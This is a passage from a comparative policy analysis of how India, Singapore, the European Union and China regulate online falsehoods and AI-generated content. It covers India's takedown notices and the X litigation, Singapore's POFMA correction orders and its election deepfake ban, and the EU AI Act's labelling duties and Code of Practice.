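An officer can't lawfully demand a post's removal only because it is false. The notice must cite a law that the post breaks, and publishing an inaccurate figure about the railways is not in itself an offence.

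But falsehood is an element of several offences. India's criminal code of 2023 punishes "false or misleading information" that jeopardises the country's sovereignty, unity and integrity or security, and a defamation complaint usually depends on whether an allegation is true. An officer who cites such a provision has to conclude that the post is both false and criminal, and nobody outside the government reviews either conclusion before the post is taken down. An officer might even argue that a deepfake breaks the 2026 rules' ban on deceptive depictions, in which case finding it false and likely to deceive would be enough.

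The government has therefore regained a limited form of the power that the High Court took away. The grounds for a notice are much narrower than "misleading", and a judge can review the written reasons. But the notices are in other ways broader than the fact-check unit's powers would have been, because states and police forces can issue them on any subject, with a three-hour deadline. A ministry could still get an embarrassing story removed if an officer were willing to call it criminal and the platform didn't contest the notice.

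MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), published on 30 March, proposes a further step that would matter more. Under the draft, platforms would have to follow the ministry's written advisories, clarifications and codes of practice to keep their safe harbour. The ministry calls the draft "clarificatory and procedural", and each advisory would have to name its legal basis and stay consistent with the act. But the October 2022 wording on "patently false and untrue or misleading" content is still in force, and an advisory could tell platforms what the ministry considers misleading. The draft would also extend official oversight to news and current affairs that ordinary users post. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) called for the draft's immediate withdrawal.

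When the ministry proposed the labelling rules, it warned that generative AI can produce "convincing falsehoods" that people could use to ruin reputations, influence elections or commit fraud, according to the news report carried by LexisNexis. This is a good argument for labels and for removing impersonations quickly. It is a much weaker argument for a three-hour deadline for removing written posts, because generative AI has not made their claims any harder to check against the facts.

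### X's case and the Supreme Court

X sued in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It argued that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity, and that officials can order removals only under section 69A, with its safeguards. X's lawyer complained about a railway ministry notice over real footage of a woman driving a car along a railway line. The government replied that a notice is not an order, because a platform may refuse and defend itself. To show how easily people can deceive others online, the government's lawyer, Mehta, told the judge that his team had set up an X account in the name of a non-existent "Supreme Court of Karnataka" and that X had verified it.

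Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025. He called Sahyog "an instrument of public good" and held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the freedom of speech that the constitution grants to citizens. He treated *Shreya Singhal* as a ruling on older rules that did not apply to the 2021 ones. X appealed.

Foreign companies run most of the platforms that receive notices, and under the holding about citizens they can't argue that a notice violates free speech. Indian authors can, but they usually don't see the notice. DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news organisations, tried to join X's case to make the free speech argument, but Nagaprasanna rejected its application.

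On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed four cases while it considered a government request to move them to Delhi. The cases are X's appeal, DigiPub's appeal, and petitions in Bombay by Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani (*Union of India v. Digipub News India Foundation*, 2026). The government also asked the court to hear them together with its appeal over the fact-check unit, according to The Tech Trace, which reviewed the petition. The government argued that the Bombay and Karnataka courts had drawn opposite conclusions from *Shreya Singhal*, leaving platforms unsure of the constitutional limits across the country.

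The Tech Trace objects that the two rules address different questions, since one covers what users may not post and the other covers how platforms remove it. The distinction is not quite that sharp, because the notice rule contains its own list of unlawful content. Both disputes also depend on whether a platform should lose its immunity for disagreeing with an official, so a joint hearing would make sense, provided the judges keep the differences in mind. Notices cite an offence and give reasons, which the fact-check unit did not have to do, so the court could uphold one rule and strike down the other.

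The government later used the same procedure against a case that sought more regulation. Vikas Vijay Nair had asked the Gujarat High Court for a comprehensive system to control deepfakes, particularly those of constitutional and statutory authorities. The Supreme Court stayed that case too and set 5 October as the date for the government's transfer request, Business Standard reported on 13 September.

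The stays halted the lawsuits but not the notices, so Sahyog keeps operating while the challenges to it wait.

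## Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's falsehoods law, POFMA, has been in force since October 2019. An order normally goes to the author of the post, the post stays up with a government correction attached, and the government publishes its reasons. In India, by contrast, the author may never see the official notice that gets a post removed. However, a Singaporean minister decides what is false, and may be ruling on criticism of the government.

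### How a minister orders a correction

Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019), any minister can order a correction if somebody has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister believes that acting on it is in the public interest. A statement can be words, a picture or a sound, so the act covers deepfakes as well as articles. It is a statement of fact if a reasonable person would take it for one, and it is false if it is misleading, even if only in part or because of its context. A post counts as communicated in Singapore if even one user there can open it. The minister can order a correction even if the author doesn't know that the statement is false.

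The act lists six public interest grounds, including security, public health, the conduct of elections and relations between ethnic or other groups. The widest is preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in how the government or a public body does its work. Almost any serious accusation against a ministry would reduce confidence in it if believed, so this ground does little to restrain a minister facing criticism.

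The POFMA Office has to carry out the minister's instructions, so it provides no independent check. In December 2019, for example, the manpower minister acted against the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party that had written about professionals losing their jobs. The party had until the next afternoon to put a notice at the top of an article and two Facebook posts. The notice began "This post contains a false statement of fact", contradicted the party's claim and linked to a government page.

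Ignoring a correction direction is a crime punishable by a fine of up to S$20,000 and up to 12 months in prison, according to We, The Citizens' *WTC Wrap* (2026), a newsletter by the journalist Kirsten Han. In October 2026 the activist Kokila Annamalai contested a charge of defying a direction, in the first trial of its kind, CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) reported. Singapore has much less power over publishers abroad. When the Malaysian news site MalaysiaNow received a direction, it publicly refused to comply and said it would post its refusal in place of the correction notice, according to The Straits Times.

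The government can also give orders to platforms and internet providers. The table shows the number of each kind of order up to 1 July 2026, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). The orders arose from 92 cases, and the totals include a few that the government later cancelled or lifted.

| Order | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
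| Correction direction | The person who published the statement | Publish the government's notice | 146 |
| Stop communication direction | The person who published the statement | Stop publishing it, which can mean deleting it | 0 |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried it | Send a correction to every user who accessed it | 39 |
| Disabling direction | The platform that carried it | Block it for users in Singapore | 0 |
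| General correction direction | Major platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Show a correction to all their users or readers in Singapore | 5 |
| Account restriction direction | A major platform | Stop bots or fake accounts from reaching users in Singapore | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers | Block the website or page | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform | Block a declared online location that has broken its conditions | 3 |

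A "declared online location" is a website or page that has carried at least three different falsehoods within six months, each the subject of a direction. Its owner must warn visitors about the declaration and may not make money from the page. The government had made 27 such declarations by July 2026, and 16 had expired.

Ministers have never used the two orders that remove an individual falsehood. That supports the government's claim that POFMA corrects speech rather than deleting it, but the eight blocking and disabling orders blocked users in Singapore from whole sites or pages. In February 2020 Facebook had to block the page of the States Times Review, a site critical of the government, and called the order disproportionate.

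### Appealing to the minister, then to a judge

Someone who disputes a correction direction must first ask the minister who ordered it to change or cancel it. If the minister refuses, the person can go to the High Court, which can set the direction aside on only three grounds:

- the person did not communicate the statement in Singapore
- the statement is true, or is not a statement of fact
- it is technically impossible to comply

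Judges hearing an appeal against a correction order cannot consider whether the correction was in the public interest. The notice stays up during the appeal unless the recipient has an arguable case that compliance is impossible.

The SDP took the jobs dispute to the High Court. So did The Online Citizen, an independent news site that had repeated an allegation by Lawyers for Liberty, a Malaysian group, that Singapore's prison officers kicked prisoners' necks when the rope broke during a hanging. Both lost, but the two High Court judges disagreed about who had to prove what. The higher court resolved the matter in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), which also upheld the law as constitutional and set out a test with five steps:

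1. Work out what the minister meant by the statement identified as false.
2. Ask whether the post contains that statement, as a significant part of its likely audience in Singapore would understand it.
3. Ask whether a reasonable person would take the statement as a claim of fact.
4. Ask whether it is false or misleading.
5. Ask whether somebody communicated it in Singapore.

A court can set the direction aside if the answer at any step from the second onwards is no. Asking how an audience would understand the post protects its author when a minister attributes to it a claim it does not make. One of the SDP's Facebook posts had a graphic showing a fall in "local" employment among professionals, managers, executives and technicians. The minister took "local" to include permanent residents. The Court of Appeal found that the post did not make a claim about permanent residents, since the party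 had evidently meant only citizens, as the constitutional law blog I-CONnect explains. The court therefore set aside half of one of the three directions issued to the party.

The same step can also hurt a careful author. What the author meant is irrelevant, and the judges said courts should allow for readers who take a passage out of context because of a headline or an outsized graphic. They added that a merely theoretical reading would not be enough.

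Under the ruling, the speaker must first show "a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion" that the direction is wrong, which the judges called a low bar, meant to filter out hopeless challenges. The minister must then produce evidence that the direction was right, and the judges decide on the balance of probabilities. They determine the facts afresh, without deferring to the minister. News reports often say that the speaker bears the burden of proof and leave out the minister's part.

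One High Court judge, Ang Cheng Hock, had put the burden on the minister from the start, partly because a minister has far more information than most speakers. The Court of Appeal replied that the minister must already have stated the basis for calling the statement false, so the speaker has something specific to answer. This requirement is much better than India's 2023 rule, which required no reasons, but it helps the speaker less when the stated basis is only what officials know. The judges accepted that such knowledge could be enough in the hanging case, because the prison service knows how it carries out executions. An outsider with an anonymous source would struggle to raise a suspicion about the official account.

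The Online Citizen argued that it had reported the allegation without vouching for it. It lost because repeating a falsehood online counts as communicating it. The correction notice at least attributed the claims to Lawyers for Liberty, so readers could tell whose statement the government was denying. Patel pointed out that India's rule left that open.

### How often challenges succeed

By June 2024, ministers had issued 113 correction directions. Recipients had applied 14 times to have directions cancelled, and ministers had agreed once, according to *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* (Goh, 2024), a Straits Times report based on every order up to then. That case concerned the East Asia Forum, an Australia-based site that had published an article by a Singapore academic. The academic had already apologised and asked for the article's removal, so the cancellation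 was hardly an admission of error. Ministers also allowed three requests to vary a direction because the recipients could not comply for technical reasons.

Eight of the 13 unsuccessful applicants went to the High Court. The courts dismissed six cases, one applicant withdrew, and the SDP won in part. The government then issued a fresh direction to the party.

These figures do not show whether ministers are usually right. Few challenges may succeed because ministers pick cases they can easily win, or because the grounds of appeal are too narrow or people with good cases cannot afford to sue. The SDP's case suggests that persistence matters. The manpower minister refused the party's application in one working day, and the High Court ruled against the party within a month of its filing there. The party won its partial victory in October 2021, almost 22 months after the direction, and the faulty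 notice remained in force throughout.

### The Online Citizen and the newspaper notices

The Online Citizen has received more directions than almost any other publisher. In a joint statement with the law ministry on 25 March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI (2026), counted 24 against the site and its affiliated pages over six years. It said that court challenges to three had failed and that the site had not disputed 20 others. The remaining direction had been issued two days earlier.

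That direction concerned three main falsehoods that the government identified in an article about Lucien Wong's reappointment as attorney-general (Mothership, 2026). The law minister, Edwin Tong, ordered the editor, Terry Xu, and his Taiwanese publishing company to carry notices online and in The Straits Times, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026). Ministers had never before used their power to require a printed notice. Xu had to pay S$10,400 for the space.

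The notice appeared on 26 March, and that day Xu received a second order to print one at the same price. The dispute began when Declassified UK, a British investigative site, published data suggesting that two Singapore passport holders served in the Israeli military during the Gaza conflict. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that his ministry had no substantiated information about this and had asked Israel, which had not replied. The Online Citizen called his answer "careful, precise, and notably incomplete".

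The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of correction direction under the POFMA 2019* (2026) lists six false statements in that article. According to the ministry, the article claimed that Shanmugam had deliberately given incomplete answers, that the government could identify the two people, and that it had held back to protect relations with Israel. The ministry replied that it knew nothing about the two beyond what Declassified UK had published.

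The Online Citizen's *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) contends that the ministry recast the outlet's inferences as claims of inside knowledge. One such inference was that a formal request to Israel implied that the government had something specific to go on. The article also quotes Shanmugam's assurance to parliament in 2019 that the law would not cover views based on accurate facts.

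Under the Court of Appeal's test, the ministry has a reasonable case on the claim about identities, because many readers could have concluded that the government knew who the two people were. Its case is weaker on the claim that Shanmugam's answers were deliberately incomplete, which is largely a judgement about a politician's candour. The government held the evidence on both claims, and the minister who ordered the correction was the one whose answers the article had criticised. Patel and Chandurkar found India's fact-check unit unlawful partly because it would similarly have made the government a judge in its own cause.

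The Online Citizen also sees a contradiction in the ministry's position. The ministry had issued no direction against Declassified UK because it could not verify the underlying claim, yet it declared The Online Citizen's inferences about the same affair false. This objection fails because a government can lack information about two passport holders and still know why it did not act. Leaving the unverified claim alone was good practice.

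However, one of the six statements was that the government had spared Declassified UK because its claim was true. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, had warned in 2024 that some people might assume a statement was probably true if no direction had been issued against it. Any state that certifies only some falsehoods will face this problem, but can reduce it by publicly explaining, as the ministry did here, why it has not ruled on a claim.

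The government has given two reasons for the printed notices. MDDI (2026) told parliament in April that falsehoods also spread offline, so the correction had to reach people there. The home affairs ministry added that the notice was "for accountability". The first reason doesn't explain why Xu had to pay, because ministers can also direct a newspaper to carry a correction, and the government can buy advertisements itself. Charging the publisher makes more sense as a deterrent, and it is a harsh one for a site that, as a declared online location, is not allowed to earn money from its pages.

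Gerald Giam, an opposition MP, asked how the government would keep printed notices from becoming a financial penalty. MDDI (2026) referred him to the April reply, which does not mention cost.

Xu had to pay for corrections before he could challenge either order, whereas a newspaper that loses a libel case may have to pay for one after a court has ruled. A government could fairly argue that people who spread falsehoods should pay to correct them, but We, The Citizens points out that most people and organisations could not afford to do that and then go to court. The 20 directions that the site did not dispute are therefore weak evidence that it agreed with them, and the site says that its compliance "does not constitute agreement".

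### The AI videos about the prime minister

Under POFMA, officials need only find that a video's claim is false, not that AI made the video, so they can often do without an AI detector. But the law has played little part in Singapore's most prominent recent case of AI-generated falsehoods.

Nearly 300 AI-generated videos in Chinese appeared on YouTube from late 2024 onwards and drew millions of views, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong*. About seven in ten concerned the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Some announced that he had fallen from power, and others that his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to dismiss him. Google closed several of the accounts within 12 hours of hearing about them, but replacements soon appeared.

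When an opposition MP, Fadli Fawzi, asked why the government had issued no correction direction, MDDI (2026) replied that Singaporeans would recognise the storylines as "entirely made-up". It added that the press had reported the government's statement and that YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts under its own rules.

Before acting against a falsehood, the government evidently also considers whether people are likely to believe it and whether somebody else has already dealt with it. This restraint is sensible, since much false content does little harm, and anyone in Singapore could check whether Wong was still prime minister. But the ministry offered no evidence that viewers had recognised the videos as fake. Another opposition MP, Sylvia Lim, asked whether the government tests deepfakes on vulnerable groups before deciding that the fabrication is obvious. MDDI (2026) confirmed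 in May that POFMA covers deepfakes and said that it weighs a range of factors "holistically", but it gave no threshold and did not say whether any such testing takes place.

YouTube's removals were also a poor substitute for a correction, because deleting a video does not tell people who have already watched it that it was false. A targeted correction direction would have required YouTube to notify all of those users. Ministers had issued 39 such directions by July 2026.

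The Online Citizen argues that ministers justified the law in 2019 by pointing to bots, fake accounts and foreign states, but have mostly used it against politicians, independent media and activists. The site is not neutral, but Goh's figures partly support its claim. By June 2024, 60 of the 163 orders of all kinds had gone to three recipients, namely The Online Citizen and its successor site, the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam, and Alex Tan, who ran the States Times Review. Ministers have also never issued an account restriction direction, the order designed for bots and fake accounts.

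This pattern need not reflect bias. A correction direction needs an identifiable recipient whom Singapore can prosecute, and a critic with a name and a local address is far easier to reach than an anonymous channel abroad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, describes anonymous messages during the pandemic that blamed particular ethnic groups for spreading the virus, when the government had nobody to send a direction to. POFMA still works best against people who sign their names, and AI makes anonymous campaigns easier to run.

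POFMA does not cover intimate deepfakes that make no factual claim, but since 29 June 2026 victims have been able to report them directly to a new Online Safety Commission, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

### The ban on faked candidates

On 15 October 2024, Singapore's parliament passed a separate law for elections (Chin, *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections*, 2024). It came into force in January 2025 (The Star, *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads*, 2025). MDDI, the ministry, said that POFMA could deal with individual falsehoods but that the government needed a more targeted power over deepfakes of candidates (*New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, 2024).

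The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) prohibits online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not say or do. The ban runs from the writ that starts an election until the polls close. It covers only depictions that are digitally made or altered and realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe them. "Advertising" includes any online material that could reasonably be seen as helping or harming a candidate's chances, so an ordinary user's post can qualify.

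The bill's examples show that a small alteration is enough for the ban to apply. One is a genuine speech with a long pause inserted between two sentences. Another is a speech in which a candidate promised public housing on a piece of vacant land, edited so that the candidate seems to be speaking at a temple. Under this strict approach, it is unclear whether a faithful AI dub of a candidate's speech into another language would be allowed. The ban does not cover a genuine clip with a false caption, because the recording itself is unaltered.

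The Returning Officer, who runs the election, decides whether content breaks the ban and can order the person who posted it, a social media service or an internet provider to take it down or block it. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. For anyone else, the maximum penalty is a S$1,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Private messages and election news from authorised news agencies are exempt, and so is a person who had no reason to believe the content was fake.

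Candidates can ask the Returning Officer to act and can declare that they did not say what the recording shows. The law relies on the person who knows best whether the recording is genuine, but who may also have the strongest motive to lie. A candidate could call a damaging but genuine recording a deepfake and have it blocked until polling day. Knowingly making a false declaration is therefore an offence that can cost the candidate the seat. This is a serious deterrent to claiming the liar's dividend, but the penalty applies only if someone later proves that the recording was genuine, by which time people have voted.

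Singapore held its first general election under the ban in 2025, after a nine-day campaign. The minister responsible, Josephine Teo, later said that the country had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes and most AI-generated content was light-hearted, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*. The ban may have discouraged forgers, or few people may have wanted to make malicious deepfakes anyway.

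The more troubling material fell largely outside the ban. More than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram spread misleading claims about political parties, and many of them reportedly used AI-generated pictures to pose as Singaporeans. The ban applies to depictions of candidates, so it does not cover a picture of an invented voter, even if the accompanying post is false.

Singapore has no general duty to label AI-generated content. Alex Yeo, an MP, asked whether the government had considered one like the European Union's. In August 2026, MDDI (2026) answered that it would keep watching developments abroad and see how watermarking and provenance standards mature before deciding whether to make them compulsory. The caution is understandable because files lose their marks easily, but it leaves Singapore with binding findings and without the milder alternative of a labelling duty.

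### Could a judge decide first?

The government's main defence of POFMA is that readers see both sides. Its spokespeople told The Straits Times that "a discerning reader" can compare the falsehood with the facts and decide. Tan describes the correction direction as a right of reply written into law, which is a fair description when the article stays online. Keeping the article up is an advantage over the deletions in India, which leave readers nothing to compare. The government also publishes its reasons, so outsiders can examine its argument, as The Online Citizen did point by point in March 2026. None of this shows whether the notices change anyone's mind.

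A newspaper that prints a reply doesn't normally have to declare its own article false, but the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP) had to publish a notice in the government's words, under its own name, before any judge had looked at the claim. Alton Chua, of Nanyang Technological University, says the government has used the law in a measured way, but that it is hard to tell whether ministers have spared academics or academics have censored themselves.

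The Workers' Party, Singapore's main opposition party, wants courts to approve orders before they take effect. The usual objection is that this would take too long, but a judge could often review a draft order in the time the government already takes. The Straits Times found that orders came an average of 6.25 days after the post, although the most common gap was one day. In urgent cases, such as a false report during the pandemic that a train station had closed, a minister could issue a temporary notice that would lapse unless a judge confirmed it.

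Singapore has already accepted part of the argument, because senior civil servants issue the directions in place of ministers during election campaigns. In 2020 they issued 20 correction directions between the writ and polling day. They still work for the government, so they are far from independent. But the arrangement shows that ministers can hand over the decision when they have a personal stake in it, and Shanmugam had one when he ordered a correction to an article about his own answers.

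## The European Union's labelling duties

Singapore's government is waiting to see how labelling works abroad before it makes AI labels compulsory. The main example is the European Union, where labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026 under Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. AI companies and professional publishers must disclose that content is AI-generated. Regulators can fine them if they don't, but no official decides whether the content is true.

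### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires companies that supply generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce so that software can recognise them as AI-generated, and to give people a way to detect the marks. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), standard editing such as colour correction, blurring a face or translating a text needs no mark. Under the same guidelines, a company must mark a photograph if its AI has removed a person in a way that changes the meaning, and must mark realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

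Under the EU's rules, a minister's Hindi speech dubbed by AI into Tamil in her own voice would need a mark, while a written AI translation of it would not. Nobody would have to check whether the dub is faithful, as they would under India's rules, but a faithful dub would get the same mark as a slanderous fake.

Under Article 50(4), people and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose any deepfake they make, in a way that viewers will notice without special software. The definition of a deepfake includes people and events that could plausibly exist, so a campaign picture of an invented voter counts, though Singapore's ban on faked candidates would not cover it. The duty also binds public authorities, so a European government that altered an arrest photograph, as the White House did, would have to label it.

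The EU defines a deepfake as content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", and the Commission takes "truthful" to include factual correctness. A regulator might therefore have to decide whether a depicted event happened, but it will seldom need to, because content that falsely appears authentic already qualifies. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The video is a deepfake even if the results are accurate and the chief executive approved every word.

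AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. A regulator would ask whether a newspaper checked its AI-written article, but would leave it to the newspaper to judge whether the facts are right. The exception does not cover pictures, so the newspaper must still label a deepfake that illustrates the article.

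Satire and art have a lighter disclosure duty. The maker of a video in which the prime minister sings about his own tax bill must disclose the use of AI, but can do so in the credits or beside the video. The ordinary duty applies if the satire isn't evident to the audience or if the work is partly informative. This is safer for satirists than India's rules, under which a platform might have to block a realistic parody that it considers deceptive.

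The police exception is harder to defend. Authorities need not disclose AI content if a law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. That makes sense for an undercover operation, but the Commission's example is an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. Readers have a strong interest in knowing that nobody checked it.

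### Who must label a forged speech

Suppose somebody uses AI to make a realistic video of a finance minister announcing a tax on savings. Whether anyone has to label it depends on who makes and publishes it.

| Who makes or carries the video | Duty to label it |
|---|---|
| A political party's paid staff | The party must label it |
| A private supporter, unpaid and acting alone | None under the AI Act |
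| A satirical programme that made it | The programme must label it, but less prominently |
| A broadcaster that shows the supporter's video | None under the AI Act, though media rules may require a label |
| A social media platform that hosts it | None under the AI Act |

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media is a personal activity outside the act's scope, unless the person regularly earns money from it. The Commission's May 2026 draft had taken the opposite view of deepfakes that private people make public.

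The final version stays close to the act, which excludes "purely personal, non-professional activity", but it exempts many people whom voters would expect a deepfake law to cover. A party's duty covers a volunteer who makes a deepfake on its behalf, but not one who acts alone. A party could exploit this, because a regulator would have to prove that the party was involved.

The company whose AI made the video must still mark the file in every case. If the supporter used a mainstream tool, the video should contain evidence that AI made it, even though no label appears on screen.

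### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't prescribe particular techniques, so six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting of a voluntary code that shows companies how to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, has one section for AI companies and another for organisations that publish deepfakes or AI text.

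AI companies that sign must normally mark content in two ways, with a digitally signed record in the file's metadata and with a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs neither. Many false posts about a minister would be shorter than that.

Signatories must also provide detection tools, usually for free. Regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers get unlimited free use. A company may restrict its text detector to verified experts, because weak results could mislead the public. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed, time-stamped copy of the result that identifies the file. In a dispute over whether a video is AI-generated, a court could then see what the tool had reported.

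Detectors that look for accidental traces of AI are optional under the code because, according to its drafters, they are "not deemed mature enough" to meet the act's standards. India's rules depend on such detectors to catch undeclared uploads.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. Until then, a fact-checker who finds no watermark with one detector has to try the others.

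Organisations that publish deepfakes can use a free EU icon that reads "AI", "AI generated" or "AI modified". The last two versions exist because people in user tests understood explicit wording better. Video labels must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people share clips. The code encourages publishers to say what AI changed but does not require it, so a documentary that used AI to replace a witness's face might be labelled only "AI modified". Publishers must review well-supported complaints about wrong or missing labels.

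The drafters write that disclosure is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so on 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories can now rely on the code to show that they comply, and regulators will focus on whether they follow it. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) stresses that signing is not a safe harbour, because authorities can still investigate. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties and may have to explain how their own measures compare with the code, so the code is likely to become the practical standard for them too.

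### Deadlines, fines and early compliance

Generative AI systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) points out that most popular chatbots and image generators fall into that group. The extra time did not apply to the duty to label deepfakes. But a deepfake made before 2 August needs no label even if published later, so a publisher accused of omitting the label could claim that the deepfake was made before then.

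A ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent also took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The EU was right to ban these systems, since a label does little for the person in the picture.

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, handle most enforcement of Article 50. The AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those where one company supplies both the system and the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

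About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. On 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for AI companies and 219 the section for publishers. The list included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, but not xAI, Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, or the developers of the open-weight video programs Wan, Hunyuan and LTX. Most signatories to the publishers' section were consultancies, advertising agencies, small companies and news sites. They included the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, but no national ministry or political party.

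Absence from the list isn't evidence of a violation, since companies can comply in other ways, and a signature is only a promise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text written by its model Claude. Google opened its watermark detector to the public in October. These steps show that large companies are marking AI output, but not that publishers are labelling deepfakes.

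### What the Digital Services Act adds

The private supporter's video may still get a label because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take steps to reduce them. One step the act lists is to mark realistic fakes prominently, including videos spliced by hand. But platforms choose among the listed steps, so this is weaker than a labelling duty.

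Platforms can use the marks that AI companies add under Article 50 of the AI Act to find AI-generated videos automatically. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve those marks, but a platform that strips metadata from uploads doesn't break the Act.

The DSA also requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers. National regulators appoint these organisations for their expertise, and they can be charities or public bodies such as police units. The platform still decides what to do with a report. Trusted flaggers' role is limited to illegal content, and a false statement is not illegal merely because it is false. Officials sometimes blur this distinction. When Germany's regulator appointed its first trusted flagger in October 2024, its president promised the quick removal of hate and fake news. The agency later added the word "illegal"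 to both terms.

National laws decide much of what is illegal, and some of them require officials to rule on truth. The DSA's procedures for illegal content apply to these laws too. In 2020 Hungary made it a crime to spread falsehoods that hinder the government's response to an emergency. In the three months before a national election, a French judge can, within 48 hours, order platforms to stop the deliberate mass spread of false claims that could distort the vote. The French law at least gives the decision to a judge, which Singapore's opposition has asked for without success.

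People in the EU whose posts a platform removes or demotes have much better remedies than people in India. The platform must tell them why, and they can complain to it free of charge, take the case to an independent dispute body whose decision is not binding, or go to court. It is less clear whether these rights cover a mistaken "AI-generated" label, which can discredit a genuine recording without hiding it.

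### Where public authorities still have influence

The Commission supervises the largest platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold blue verification ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts. The Commission did not have to rule on whether any post was true. The fine still addressed a source of deception, since accounts with paid ticks had spread the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon.

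But the Commission is also the EU's executive, and its members have political views. In August 2024, shortly before X broadcast an interview with Donald Trump, the commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter warning X's owner, Elon Musk, about harmful content and the company's duties under the DSA. The Commission said it had not agreed the letter's timing or wording, but a platform under investigation could hardly ignore it. Such pressure resembles the Indian government's use of safe harbour, because a duty to reduce "risks" is vague enough for a platform to delete lawful posts as a precaution. It can also be harder to challenge than an Indian takedown notice, since no official has ordered the removal of any particular post.

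The DSA gives the Commission extra powers in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess whether their services are making the threat worse and to take measures against it. The platforms choose the measures. The decision lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it once for up to three more. This is much milder than a power to order the removal of a named post, but the Commission still decides what counts as a crisis and would fine a platform that did too little.

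The EU also publishes official denials. Its diplomatic service runs EUvsDisinfo, a website that lists and rebuts claims the service regards as pro-Kremlin disinformation. In 2018 the service withdrew entries about three Dutch news outlets after they objected, and the Dutch parliament called for the site to close. The entries had no legal force, so the outlets did not need to get an order overturned.

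### China's graded labels

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more of the work. AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata to their output. Platforms then check each upload and tell viewers how strong the evidence of AI origin is:

- If the metadata shows that the file is AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares that the file is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
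- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content.

Graded labels are more honest than a bare "fake" because they show uncertainty. It is odd, though, that when a user admits to using AI, the platform may say only "possibly", since the user usually knows the answer. The "suspected" label is the riskiest because it can depend on unreliable detectors. A bystander's genuine video might get it, and many viewers would probably read "suspected" as "fake".

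The EU and China also treat the people who make synthetic media differently. Under the Chinese measures, an AI service can give a user output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. The European Commission's guidelines say companies should not process information about a file's creator in order to mark it. China also has laws under which the police punish people for spreading rumours, so a label can help officials who have already decided that a story is false.

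### Unlabelled content

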